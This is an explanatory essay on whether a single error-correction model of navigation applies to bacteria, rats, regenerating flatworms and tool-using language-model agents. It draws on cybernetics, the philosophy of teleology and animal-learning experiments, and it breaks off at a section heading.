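# Can one mathematical model of goal-directed navigation apply to cells, animals, humans and AI agents?

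## The claim and the vocabulary needed to test it

Navigation usually means reaching a particular place from any starting point and finding a way around obstacles, as ships' pilots, rats and delivery drivers do. Some biologists and cognitive scientists use the word far more broadly, to cover a bacterium following a trail of sugar, a flatworm regrowing its head, a person working through a problem and an AI program repairing faulty code. In their view, each of these closes the gap between its present state and a preferred one. Only the bacterium does so in ordinary space. The worm's cells move through a space of possible body shapes, and the program moves through a space of possible versions of the code.

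Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent statement of the claim in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*. They propose that cognitive systems move through an internal space and redraw it after new experience, in both cases by repeatedly correcting errors. They call this principle a "substrate-independent invariant of cognition", meaning roughly that it holds for every cognitive system, whatever it is made of. Their examples include salamanders that regrow limbs, tadpoles with scrambled faces that still turn into frogs with normal ones, image generators that refine noise into pictures, and language models equipped with tools.

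Critics mostly question what conclusions the mathematics supports, not the mathematics itself. Part of the difficulty is how to define "navigation". *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime moulds, reserves the word for travel along a route between points. It calls following a gradient "taxis", which requires only an ability to orient. By that definition, a bacterium following a gradient doesn't navigate. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a proposal for measuring AI behaviour with the methods of psychology, borrows the idea of a continuum from cells to machines to map abilities, but stops short of "indiscriminate attribution of mind". Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is not yet an established method for attributing goals to AI agents.

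The idea is more than eighty years old. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defined purposeful behaviour through feedback from error. Their essay grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. It became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby then described adaptation as keeping a few vital quantities within limits. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described human reasoning as a search through a "problem space", from a starting state to a goal state, using permitted moves. Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, trace their outlook to Ashby and allow any kind of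 space, including spaces of gene activity and anatomy. The 2026 paper by Hartl, Fields, Levin and a fourth author builds on that work.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) held that one analysis of behaviour covers both machines and organisms, but it already acknowledged the difficulty that "their functional study reveals deep differences".

### Three navigators

The bacterium is *Escherichia coli*, a gut microbe with six to eight rotating filaments called flagella. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives the figures. When the flagella turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell along a fairly straight "run", which lasts about a second and covers some 35 micrometres. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second, then runs in a new direction, on average 68 degrees from the old one in a thin liquid. Collisions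 with water molecules can also turn a running cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds. In a gradient of sugar or any other attractant, only the tumbling frequency changes. The cell tumbles less often while the concentration is rising and more often while it is falling, so it stays longer on headings that happen to lead towards the sugar without ever steering towards it.

Rats faced a harder task in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022). The experimenters built a square arena from a grid of ten by ten removable units, each 20 centimetres across. One unmarked unit delivered chocolate milk to a rat that waited there for five seconds. Nine rats first learned to reach it within 45 seconds on the complete floor. The experimenters then removed units to leave impassable gaps, and changed the layout 25 times, with ten trials on each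 layout and a different starting point for each trial. The milk stayed in the same place, so the rats had to make detours, sometimes away from the goal, and use shortcuts when a missing unit was put back. They improved with practice on each layout, and occasionally a rat took a nearly optimal path on its first try.

An AI agent here means a large language model (LLM), a program trained to continue text, connected to tools. The developer Simon Willison defined it in September 2025: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." To repair a faulty program, for example, the model writes a request, such as to open a file or run the tests. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses it to write the next request. *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes it as crucial that the agent get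 "ground truth" from the environment at every step, such as test output after each edit. The loop ends when the task is complete or the agent reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

### The terms, tried out on the bacterium

A *state space* is the set of states a system can be in, together with a *distance* that measures how far apart any two of them are. The simplest choice of state for the bacterium is its position in the dish. A fuller one adds its heading, whether it is running or tumbling, and the chemical condition of its receptors. The observer also chooses how to measure distance. Two cells on opposite sides of a lump of sugar are far apart in micrometres, but the distance between them may be zero if the observer compares only the sugar concentration around them.

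The *goal region* is the set of states that count as arrival. For the bacterium, it is the zone where the sugar is most concentrated. An observer defines this zone, and nothing in the cell stores its location.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the move to make in each state, or the probability of each possible move. The bacterium's policy is the probability, at each moment, that it switches from a run to a tumble, given what its receptors detect. *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation* (2026) calls the strength of that dependence the "actuator gain" and varies it in simulations. More feedback improved the cell's progress up to an optimum, then reduced it.

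A cell can drift up a gradient without choosing its direction if it runs for longer when it happens to be heading uphill. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (Endres, 2026) gives a minimal model in which every heading after a tumble is equally likely, although real cells keep some of their old heading. Let g be the relative steepness of the gradient and α the strength of the cell's response, and suppose a run at angle θ to the gradient lasts 1 + αg cos θ times as long as usual. The uphill progress from each run is its length times cos θ. The average of cos θ (1 + αg cos θ) over all directions in a plane is αg/2, so the cell drifts up the gradient at αg/2 times its swimming speed. If the cell doesn't respond to the gradient, α is zero and the uphill and downhill runs cancel.

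*Error* is the measured difference between the present state and a *set point*, the stored or built-in value that a control system compares it with. An observer with a map of the dish would measure a bacterium's error as its distance from the sugar, but the cell has no access to that distance. Methyl groups on its receptors keep a chemical record of recent conditions, and its tumbling responds to the mismatch between that record and the present. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* describes how the tumbling rate returns to its resting value when the concentration levels off, whatever the concentration is. A cell in uniformly thin sugar water therefore tumbles as often as one in uniformly rich sugar water. The first cell may still be far from a richer source, which the observer would count as error, but neither cell has any mismatch left to respond to. Anyone who writes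 that a bacterium "minimises error" therefore has to specify whether the error is the distance to the sugar or the mismatch with the cell's chemical record.

An *attractor* is a state, or a region of states, that a system's own dynamics bring it to from a range of starting points. The sugary zone is an attractor for the bacterium's position, though a loose one because the cell never stops tumbling. The resting tumble rate is an attractor for the cell's internal chemistry. Fields and Levin treat the preferred states of living things as attractors, but an attractor need not be a preferred state, since the bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble.

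A system's *substrate* is the material it is made of or runs on, such as proteins and membrane for the bacterium, neurons for the rat's brain, and silicon for the agent. *Substrate independence* is the claim that a property depends on how a system is organised and not on its material. Run-and-tumble swimming is decent evidence for this claim. *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis* (2025) cites work on a model swimmer made of three beads joined by adjustable arms. A genetic algorithm, which breeds variants and keeps the best, produced biased runs and tumbles in this swimmer too, although it has no flagella or receptor proteins.

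### Three things the claim could mean

The weakest version of the claim, the *descriptive reading*, is that one formalism can describe goal-seeking in all these systems. Fields and Levin come close to this reading when they treat statements about goals as "engineering claims", judged by how much prediction and control they provide. A fair test fixes the states, the distance measure and the goal region in advance, because any place a system ends up can be called its goal afterwards. The model must then predict what the system does from new starting points and with new obstacles in the way, and do so better than a model without goals.

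Such descriptions can fail. *Artificial chemotaxis in micro/nanomotors* (Velluvakandy, Ju and Pumera, 2026), a review of tiny synthetic swimmers, describes platinum-gold rods that gathered over 110 hours around a gel soaked in their fuel, hydrogen peroxide. The rods appeared to be seeking fuel, but they swim faster where fuel is plentiful, and randomly moving things collect where they move slowly, so they should have gathered where fuel was scarce. Later researchers proposed that currents from the gel had carried them. In a controlled gradient of fuel and salt, the rods gathered where they moved slowly.

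The *mechanistic reading* is that these systems share a control structure or algorithm that produces their goal-seeking. Hartl and colleagues commit themselves to it, saying they offer "not just descriptive parallels, but also operational mechanisms". Establishing this requires finding the parts that do the comparing and correcting, interfering with them, and checking that corresponding interference has corresponding effects in each system, because observing behaviour alone can't show that the mechanism is shared. The reading fails if equally good navigators use different control schemes.

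Arghal and colleagues show why identifying a system's goal requires examining its internal activity as well as its success rate. They had a language model move through small grid worlds whose whole layout it could see. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, its success rate was still 98.9%, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Someone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the model had a single goal, so the researchers also searched its internal activity for traces of a map and a plan.

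On the *kind reading*, the boldest of the readings, a cell, a rat and an AI agent are goal-directed, or cognitive, in the same sense. Its strongest defender is Levin (2022), who recognises no sharp line between true cognition and "just physics" in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*. He wants to say that a cell knows something without putting "knows" in quotation marks. He compares this to Newton's use of one word, "gravity", for both falling objects on Earth and the moon.

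A single theory of gravity was useful because what people learned about falling objects also applied to the moon. Similarly, if goal-directedness is a single kind of thing, researchers should be able to learn something new about cells and software from findings about how rats pursue and revise their goals. If the findings don't transfer and every system needs its own explanation, that would be evidence against a single kind. Experiments may not settle the question, though, because someone who thinks a real goal requires something to be at stake for the system, such as its own survival, can accept every result and still deny that an AI agent has goals.

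Michael Levin is an author of all three papers, which makes it easy to switch between the readings without noticing. Each reading needs its own evidence, because the descriptive reading can be true when the others are false.

### When only the description fits

In *Electric field assisted motion of a mercury droplet* (2021), Holló, Suematsu and colleagues filled a maze with dilute sulfuric acid and put an electrode at each end. A mercury droplet placed near the entrance moved to the exit by the shortest path, at about 20 centimetres a second. The whole vocabulary applies to this droplet. The state space is the set of positions in the maze, the goal region is the area around the exit electrode, and the policy is to follow the steepest local fall in electric potential. The remaining potential difference can serve as the error. This model also predicts the droplet's motion well.

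The droplet contains nothing that corresponds to a set point or a comparison. The field makes the surface tension higher on one side than the other, which makes the surface flow and moves the droplet. The experimenters chose where to put the electrodes, so the field had in effect laid out the route before the droplet moved. *Droplets*, a review of droplets as models of early cells, describes the simplest such case, a droplet with no chemistry of its own in an imposed gradient, as "closest in kind to a ball rolling down a hill". Nor does the droplet seek short routes. Given two branches of equal length, a small droplet took the wider one about 90% of the time because more current flowed there, and in more complicated networks droplets can take the longer way round. A droplet that enters the weaker branch does not go back. The rat in its arena has no field to pull it along and has to cope when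 the floor changes.

Two kinds of living cell can also fit the descriptive reading without sharing a detailed mechanism. The amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* climbs chemical gradients as *E. coli* does, and biologists can score both on the same scale, the average cosine of the angle between the cell's movement and the gradient. But the amoeba is much larger and slower, and appears to compare concentrations across its own body, estimate a direction and move that way. Endres argues that this difference in strategy affects how the two cope with noise. When a bacterium misreads its surroundings, some runs are too long and others too short, and in shallow gradients these errors cancel, whereas an amoeba that misreads its surroundings sets off in the wrong direction. When researchers plot performance against the ratio of signal to noise, measurements of *Dictyostelium* fall onto a single curve,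 but the curves from a standard model of *E. coli* do not. Both cells use feedback, but so does a thermostat, so a claim of shared mechanism has to specify the level of detail at which the mechanism is shared.

A difference in mechanism does not by itself refute the kind reading. Sharks and dolphins both swim, with different muscles and strokes, which is an example of what philosophers call multiple realisation. The mercury droplet is a stronger objection. Levin can reply with a scale that ranks systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. It runs from clocks, which can only be rewired, through thermostats, which have an adjustable set point, and trainable animals, to people, who respond to reasons. Levin also warns against attributing hopes and dreams to thermostats where that adds nothing to prediction. The droplet would presumably rank with the clocks. But if the scale has no sharp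 cutoff, the droplet is on it too, and calling a bacterium and an AI agent goal-directed "in the same sense" then gives rather little information about either.

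## What makes behaviour goal-directed

A scale with no cutoff can rank the mercury droplet, the bacterium and the AI agent, but it doesn't show which of them pursue goals. Several definitions are meant to distinguish the things that do. Engineers and philosophers wrote most of them to cover both machines and organisms, and these tend to classify too much behaviour as goal-directed. Psychologists who study animal learning use a much stricter definition, which excludes much of what rats do.

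### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth and colleagues reached their definition by repeatedly dividing behaviour in two. Behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, and it is active if the thing itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which only controls energy from outside. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning "a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation" with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is also *teleological* (from the Greek *telos*, "end") if it is controlled by negative feedback, in which the difference between the thing's present state and the goal determines what it does next and limits any output that would carry it past the goal.

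By this definition a clock has no purpose of its own, because its movement leads to no final condition. A gun has none either, because it can serve somebody's purpose but can equally well fire at random. A torpedo that homes in on its target does have a purpose. Feedback can go wrong. Some patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, can sit still, but when they lift a glass of water their hand swings further and further off course until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects behaves the same way.

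The essay classes a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is too fast for any signal from the fly to change it once it has begun. But the essay also suggests that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, which makes the strike harder to classify. Perhaps the signals that reach the frog before it strikes are enough to meet that requirement.

### Persistence and plasticity

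The biologist E. S. Russell, the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff and later the philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for signs of goal-directedness that anyone could test from outside the system. They settled on two, which Tugby describes in *Teleology* (2024). A system is *plastic* if it can reach the same goal from different starting points or by different paths, and *persistent* if it adjusts when something pushes it off course.

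Nagel's formal version describes a system S with a goal state G and parts A, B and C, each of which can be in various states. Suppose S is in G, and one part then changes in a way that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed the same. S is "directively organised" towards G if the other parts change too, so that S stays in G or returns to it. The wider the range of changes S can compensate for, the more directively organised it is. A standard example is the water content of mammalian blood, which is about 90%. When an animal drinks, its kidneys remove water faster and its muscles release less of it into the blood, until the level is back near 90%.

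A ball in a bowl also passes this test, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back after a push. Nagel saw that almost anything that settles into equilibrium would count as goal-directed, which would make the term useless, so he added the condition that the variables governing the system must be independent of each other. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that reduces the steam supply when an engine runs too fast. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so only the way the engine is built links the two. The ball fails this condition because the laws of motion alone link the force that displaces it to the force that returns it.

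In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests five versions of this condition and rejects them all. If the system needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies when a magnet beneath it supplies the second force. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnet, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood separately. Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces excludes nearly every working control system, since such systems work by matching the restoring forces to the disturbing ones. Nagel's last version allows this match if the system's own structure produces it, but a marble in a bowl also meets that requirement. The marble's return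 depends on the bowl's structure, just as the engine's steady speed depends on the governor.

Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work, and that a goal must involve something of value. That value might be the organism's own survival. Tugby mentions a simpler option, which is to accept that the ball is goal-directed to a very low degree.

### Two definitions that let the ball in

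*Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) treats persistence and plasticity as effects of a *field*, a larger physical structure that surrounds the entity and directs it. A sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched is guided by the Earth's magnetic field, which can redirect it wherever it drifts. Dung beetles use the light of the Milky Way to roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line, and they became disoriented when experimenters fitted them with shields that blocked their view of the sky. An explanation based only on the beetle's nerves and muscles would omit the light that guides it. Even the sloping bank of a lake counts as a field on this account, since it directs rainwater back to the lake from wherever the rain lands.

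The field must not fully control an entity's movement, though. McShea (2016) argues in *Freedom and purpose in biology* that persistence and plasticity appear at intermediate levels of freedom, when local forces make an entity wander but the field still partly directs it.

The turtle is a less helpful example than it looks, because something in the turtle must determine which beach it heads for. Babcock and McShea call the magnetic field the turtle's only source of information about the route to the beach. A turtle can use the field to work out where it is, but turtles that hatched on different beaches swim through the same field and head for different places.

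In *The ground of optimization*, the AI researcher Alex Flint gives a definition that needs no separate entity or field. An *optimising system* is one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. Builders, bricks and a blueprint on a closed site form such a system, because if someone removes a wall at night, the crew puts it back the next day. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because a slight nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest.

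Flint's simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and moves x downhill on the curve (x² − 2)², whose slope is 4x(x² − 2), by subtracting a thousandth of the slope at each step. If someone overwrites x while the program is running, it can still arrive at 1.414. But even for this eight-line program, the basin has limits that someone has to find. The essay wrongly takes the basin to include every number the computer can represent. From −1, the program arrives at −1.414. From 30, the first step overshoots to about −78 and each later step overshoots further.

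The ball passes Flint's test, but Flint also uses *retargetability* to separate it from more interesting systems. This is whether a tiny change to the system gives it a different target. Changing a few memory registers in a robot can make it carry a vase to a different place, but no tiny change to a ball will make it roll to a different part of the valley. A tree is in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would take the same genetic change in all its cells.

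### Knowing what the lever does

A hungry rat may press a lever because it has learned that pressing produces food, and it wants food. Or past rewards may have built a habit, so that the sight of the lever is enough to trigger a press. The rat would behave the same way during training in either case.

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that an action is goal-directed if it depends both on knowledge that the action causes the outcome and on the value the outcome has for the animal now. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine made similar conditions central to research on reward learning.

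*Outcome devaluation* tests whether behaviour depends on the current value of its outcome. In Christopher Adams and Dickinson's classic 1981 experiment, rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet, while another kind arrived regardless of what they did. The experimenters then followed one of the foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so some rats came to avoid the food they had worked for and others the free food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it delivered no food, so they couldn't learn anything new about the results of pressing. Those that had come to avoid the earned food pressed less than the others. Both groups had earned the same rewards for pressing, and both had been sick, so a habit built from past rewards would not explain the difference.

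The effect can disappear with more training. Adams reported in 1982 that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards, but not in rats that had earned 500, which kept pressing for a food they would no longer eat. Later experiments showed that the schedule of rewards also matters.

*Contingency degradation* tests for knowledge of the consequence. The experimenter goes on rewarding presses but also delivers the same reward when the rat has not pressed. What counts is the difference

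ΔP = P(reward | press) − P(reward | no press),

where each term is the probability of a reward in a short interval. If both are 0.05, ΔP is zero. Food still follows some presses, but pressing no longer gains the rat anything. A rat that has learned what pressing achieves should slow down, and thirsty rats working for water did so in an experiment that Lynn Hammond published in 1980.

Wayne Hershberger's 1986 experiment with chicks shows that behaviour can fit the broad definition but not the strict one. When a chick approached a food bowl, the bowl moved away twice as fast, and when the chick retreated, the bowl moved towards it twice as fast. To eat, a chick had to walk away from the food, but the chicks kept chasing it. Running towards food normally looks persistent and plastic, but these chicks evidently weren't running because of what they knew about the effect of running.

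Some general theories of goals use similar criteria. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, define a goal as an order of preference over the kinds of experience that an agent's behaviour is likely to produce. A rat therefore has a different goal when it is thirsty than when it is hungry, even in the same maze. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, hold that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot", and reserve human-like agency for systems that can model the consequences of actions they have not taken.

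### Five hard cases

The cases below are a ball in a bowl, a thermostat, *E. coli* in a sugar gradient, one of Adams's heavily trained rats, and a language-model agent whose prompt (the text that starts its run) states the goal of repairing some code.

| | Negative feedback | Persistence and plasticity | Directing field | Optimising system | Knowledge and present value of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
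| Ball in a bowl | No | Yes, unless Nagel's extra condition excludes it | Yes, minimally | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the room's air counts as a field | Yes, together with room and heater | No |
| Bacterium | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes, together with its dish | No |
| Rat pressing from habit | For the lever, not the food | For the lever, not the food | Yes, if the box counts as a field | For the lever, not the food | No |
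| Language-model agent | Yes, if test results guide its edits | Yes, within limits | Yes, if the prompt counts as a field | Yes, within limits | Mixed evidence |

The ball fails the feedback test because gravity moves it, which makes its behaviour passive. This exclusion may not have lasted, since Tugby notes that by 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing to call a magnetic compass purposeful.

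The thermostat passes part of the psychologists' test. Its behaviour changes as soon as someone turns the dial, much as a rat's does when a food loses its value. But if an electrician replaced the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat would turn the cooling on in a cold room and leave it on all night, because nothing in it registers the effect of its switching.

Whether the bacterium meets the 1943 definition depends on what counts as error. The definition requires the remaining difference from the goal to control the behaviour, but the cell can detect only recent changes in concentration. There is also no good evidence that a single *E. coli* could learn to swim away from sugar in order to reach it, in a setup like the one Hershberger used with chicks.

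The rat is a difficult case for the broad definitions. It will reach the lever from any corner of the box, and feedback guides its paw, so under most of these definitions it is pursuing the goal of pressing the lever. Most people would say its goal is food, but food no longer influences what it does.

A few words in the prompt can change the AI agent's target, so it does very well on Flint's measure of retargetability. The psychologists ask for more. The useless key in the grid-world experiment by Arghal and colleagues works rather like contingency degradation, since picking it up no longer helped the model reach the goal. The model usually left the key alone, but the runs in which it picked up the key look like habit. A closer copy of the rat experiment would let an agent practise a task, tell it the result is now worthless, and watch what it does before any output from its tools can correct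 it. An agent that answers once, with no tools, is more like the striking frog.

### Goals that don't exist

The cyberneticists' 1943 essay defines a goal as a correlation with another object or event. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the American philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) replies that correlated things ordinarily stand in some mutual relation, so both have to exist. But people look for things that don't exist. An alchemist's search for the philosopher's stone is plainly purposeful, yet there is no stone for the alchemist's behaviour to be correlated with, or to send the alchemist any signals.

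Israel Scheffler extended the criticism at the end of the decade in *Thoughts on teleology*. A cat can wait beside an empty mousehole, or beside an occupied one and never catch the mouse. If there is a bowl of cream near the hole, the cat's behaviour may be suited to reaching the mouse or the cream, so its movements alone don't reveal which one it is after.

Failure is the easiest of these to deal with. Nagel's definition only requires a system to tend towards its goal, so it still covers the patient who spills the water while trying to drink it. Tugby makes a similar point about functions, that a knife is for cutting even if it never cuts anything. But faulty systems are a problem for a definition based on tendencies. Bedau points out that a malfunctioning system can be persistent and plastic in pursuing the wrong state. Under such a definition, a thermostat that sticks at 30 degrees would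 count as aiming for 30, though most people would call it broken.

Goals that don't exist are a bigger problem for these definitions. The 1943 definition fails as written. Flint's also fails, because the alchemist's laboratory can't tend towards an arrangement that contains the stone if no such arrangement is possible. Definitions based on persistence and plasticity have the same problem. The field account can handle a goal that no longer exists if the field remains. For example, a turtle could still navigate to a beach that now lies under a hotel. To explain the alchemist, Babcock and McShea would have to count the wish for the stone as a field. They do allow wants and intentions as fields, but this puts the goal back inside the person's head.

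Feedback theorists can give the same answer. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. On this view, the cat is waiting for the sight of a mouse, and its nervous system can hold that as a set point whether or not there is a mouse. Similarly, a thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps that set point even if the boiler is broken.

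None of the three objections refutes the psychologists' definition. No food arrives during the devaluation test, so a rat whose pressing depends on the value of that food is acting on a goal that is missing and that it will fail to reach. An experimenter can find out which of several goals an animal is pursuing by devaluing them one at a time, for example by putting the cat off cream and seeing whether it still waits by the hole.

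### Worms with two heads

Both definitions that cover missing goals, Yin's and the psychologists', require something inside the system that stands for the goal. A rat can hold this in its brain, and Levin thinks ordinary tissue can hold it too. In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion with Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock 1*, he proposes a practical test, by which a system has a goal if changing the goal is an efficient way to change what the system does, without rewiring it or managing every step. The investigator has to find where the goal is specified, alter it, and see whether the system pursues the new one unaided.

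His main evidence comes from planarians, small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. A piece from the middle of a worm normally grows a head at its front wound and a tail at its rear one. In a 2017 study, Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues cut such pieces from the species *Dugesia japonica* and kept them for three days in octanol, which closes the channels that carry electrical signals between neighbouring cells. They then moved the pieces to plain water. About a quarter grew a head at each end, and most of the others grew into normal-looking worms.

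When the experimenters later cut the two-headed worms in plain water, the pieces grew two heads again, and kept doing so after further cuts. More strangely, when they cut the normal-looking worms in plain water, about a quarter of the pieces grew two heads, even though there had been no exposure to octanol since the first treatment. The worms' genes had not changed, and a drug that blocks an ion pump could return two-headed worms to growing one head.

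In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin interpret the pattern of voltages across the worm's tissue as a rewritable memory of what a correct worm looks like. The cells build towards it and stop when they match it. A one-headed worm can carry the pattern for a two-headed one, so they argue that the pattern represents something that isn't there yet, which is what Taylor's objection calls for.

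The proportions don't fit this reading very well. On the podcast, Levin says that the cells of an altered worm consult the pattern after an injury and make two heads. But only about a quarter of the pieces from the normal-looking worms grow two heads, and Durant and colleagues call the editing "stochastic", meaning that chance plays a part. A clear instruction to make two heads should succeed more often than that. Levin could reply that the octanol blurred the memory instead of rewriting it, but then the normal-looking worms are weaker evidence that tissue can store a definite new goal.

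These results can also be explained without a stored goal. Planarians need a signalling protein called beta-catenin to make tails, and in 2008 several laboratories found that worms grow heads where their tails should be when the gene for it is suppressed. Suppose that the electrical and chemical signals at each end of the body can settle into either of two self-sustaining states, one of which leads to a head and the other to a tail. Octanol would then push the rear end of some worms into the head state, where it stays, and leave others so close to the boundary between the states that a new cut pushes about a quarter of their pieces into the head state. That would explain why the change persists, why it appears in those proportions and why the genes are unchanged. The tissue would resemble a bowl with two dips, in which one hard shake can move a ball permanently from one dip to the other.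 It wouldn't need to store the number of heads or compare the body with a target.

Babcock and McShea use the same worms as evidence for a directing field. In the podcast discussion, McShea agrees with Levin that a large-scale pattern governs the cells, but he dislikes the word "encoding", which he considers a term for machines. All three can accept the same experimental results. To favour a stored target over a system that just settles into one of two stable states, an experimenter would have to set the pattern to many different values, such as an extra head at a chosen place on the body, and show that the cells build each one and then stop.

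A thermostat responds as soon as somebody turns the dial, but by Levin's own account, a one-headed worm with a two-headed pattern does nothing about the mismatch until it is injured. This difference counts against comparing the worm to a thermostat. If the worm's tissue compares the body with a stored target at all, it apparently does so only after a wound.

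## What a space is, and what moving through it means

When we say that a worm's tissue builds towards a body shape, we treat the shape as a place, with other shapes nearer to it or further away. Fields and Levin propose that any state space can be treated this way. Distance in such a space can be as simple as the number of letters at which two stretches of DNA differ.

Most of the examples come from biology. A cell's position in *transcriptional space* is its pattern of gene expression, meaning how many RNA copies, or transcripts, it holds of each gene. Its position in *physiological space* is a set of quantities such as the concentrations of ions inside it, and the cell moves through this space by opening and closing channels in its membrane. *Metabolic space* covers the state of its chemistry. *Morphospace* is the space of body shapes.

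Competence in any of these spaces means reaching the goal region from varied starting points. When a salamander's limb is cut at any point along its length, the cells regrow the missing part and stop when the limb is complete. In tadpoles with scrambled faces, the eyes and jaws move along routes they would never normally take, and sometimes overshoot and come back. The best example may be the newt's kidney tubule, whose wall is normally formed by several cells joining together. When experimenters enlarge the cells, fewer of them form the wall. At the largest sizes the mechanism changes, and a single cell bends round on itself to leave a channel of the usual width.

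Fields and Levin explain such cases with a hierarchy. An organ reshapes the landscape its cells respond to, so each cell only has to go "downhill" towards lower energy, and the combined result serves the organ. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, adds that the parts also reshape the larger system's landscape. Fields and Levin use the hierarchy to distinguish cells from water running down a hill, since no larger system spent energy shaping the hill. But the mercury droplet in its maze also followed a slope that people had shaped for a purpose, by placing electrodes, and the intelligence in that experiment presumably belongs to them. An observer who sees only a cell's movement can't tell how much of its competence comes from the landscape.

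They also propose that evolution reused one strategy in new spaces. Evolution could keep a feedback loop while changing its sensor, set point or means of acting. Cells used electrical signals to coordinate the building of bodies long before neurons existed. In this account, the same kind of network later began to control movement, once its signals had sped up from minutes to milliseconds. The two jobs can overlap, as in the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which moves by growing, so its behaviour is a change of shape. Neurons and other cells share ion channels and electrical connections, which is good evidence that nervous systems inherited old parts. It is weaker evidence that they inherited a strategy, because the same parts can support many control schemes.

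### Further away by which measure?

Fields and Levin suggest that the ability to cross a space without getting stuck at a local optimum could become a formal measure of a system's IQ in that space. The preprint of Levin's essay, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), gives the example of a dog separated from its goal by a fence. The dog has to move away from the goal to get around the fence, and its willingness to do so is a measure of its patience or foresight. To apply this to a cell, a biologist has to know which states are further from the goal, and there is more than one way to measure that distance.

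Suppose a cell holds 100 RNA copies of gene A and one copy of gene B, and its goal state is 800 copies of A and one of B. On the way there, it passes through a state with 800 copies of A and 16 of B. One measure of distance adds up the differences in the number of copies. Another adds up the doublings and halvings, much as biologists do when they report "fold changes".

| State | Copies of A | Copies of B | Distance to goal, in copies | Distance to goal, in doublings |
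|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 | 700 | 3 |
| Middle | 800 | 16 | 15 | 4 |
| Goal | 800 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Measured in copies, the route is 715 + 15 = 730 long and the shortest possible route is 700, so the cell goes almost straight to its goal, and it gets closer at every step. Measured in doublings, the route is 7 + 4 = 11 long, the shortest is 3, and the first step takes the cell further from its goal. By the standard of the dog and the fence, the same route shows foresight only when distance is measured in doublings.

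Counting copies makes sense for measuring how much material the cell uses, and counting doublings is better if the cell responds to relative changes. A third option is to count the moves that the cell's own machinery can make, so the measure at least depends on what the cell can do. If one regulatory protein always raises A and B together, the middle state is a single move from the start, and there may be no direct route to the goal.

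Fields and Levin give a general way to construct a space for a system with n variables, each with up to m distinguishable values. They give every value of every variable its own dimension, which makes nm dimensions in all. They use the standard distance between vectors, so two states that differ in k variables are √(2k) apart, however much each variable differs. A change from 20 to 21 degrees is as large as a change from 20 to 40. Any more useful distance has to come from outside this construction, such as from the way the variables change together.

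Whittington and McCaffary (2022) describe a related choice in a review of how brains might build mental maps. If each place on a map has only a name, finding the shortest route means searching from neighbour to neighbour. If each place has coordinates, subtracting one place's coordinates from another's gives the direction at once. For a family tree, they count links, so Bob is two steps from his grandparent Alice. The choice of representation therefore affects how much work a navigator must do, as well as how its route looks to an observer.

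### Who supplies the space

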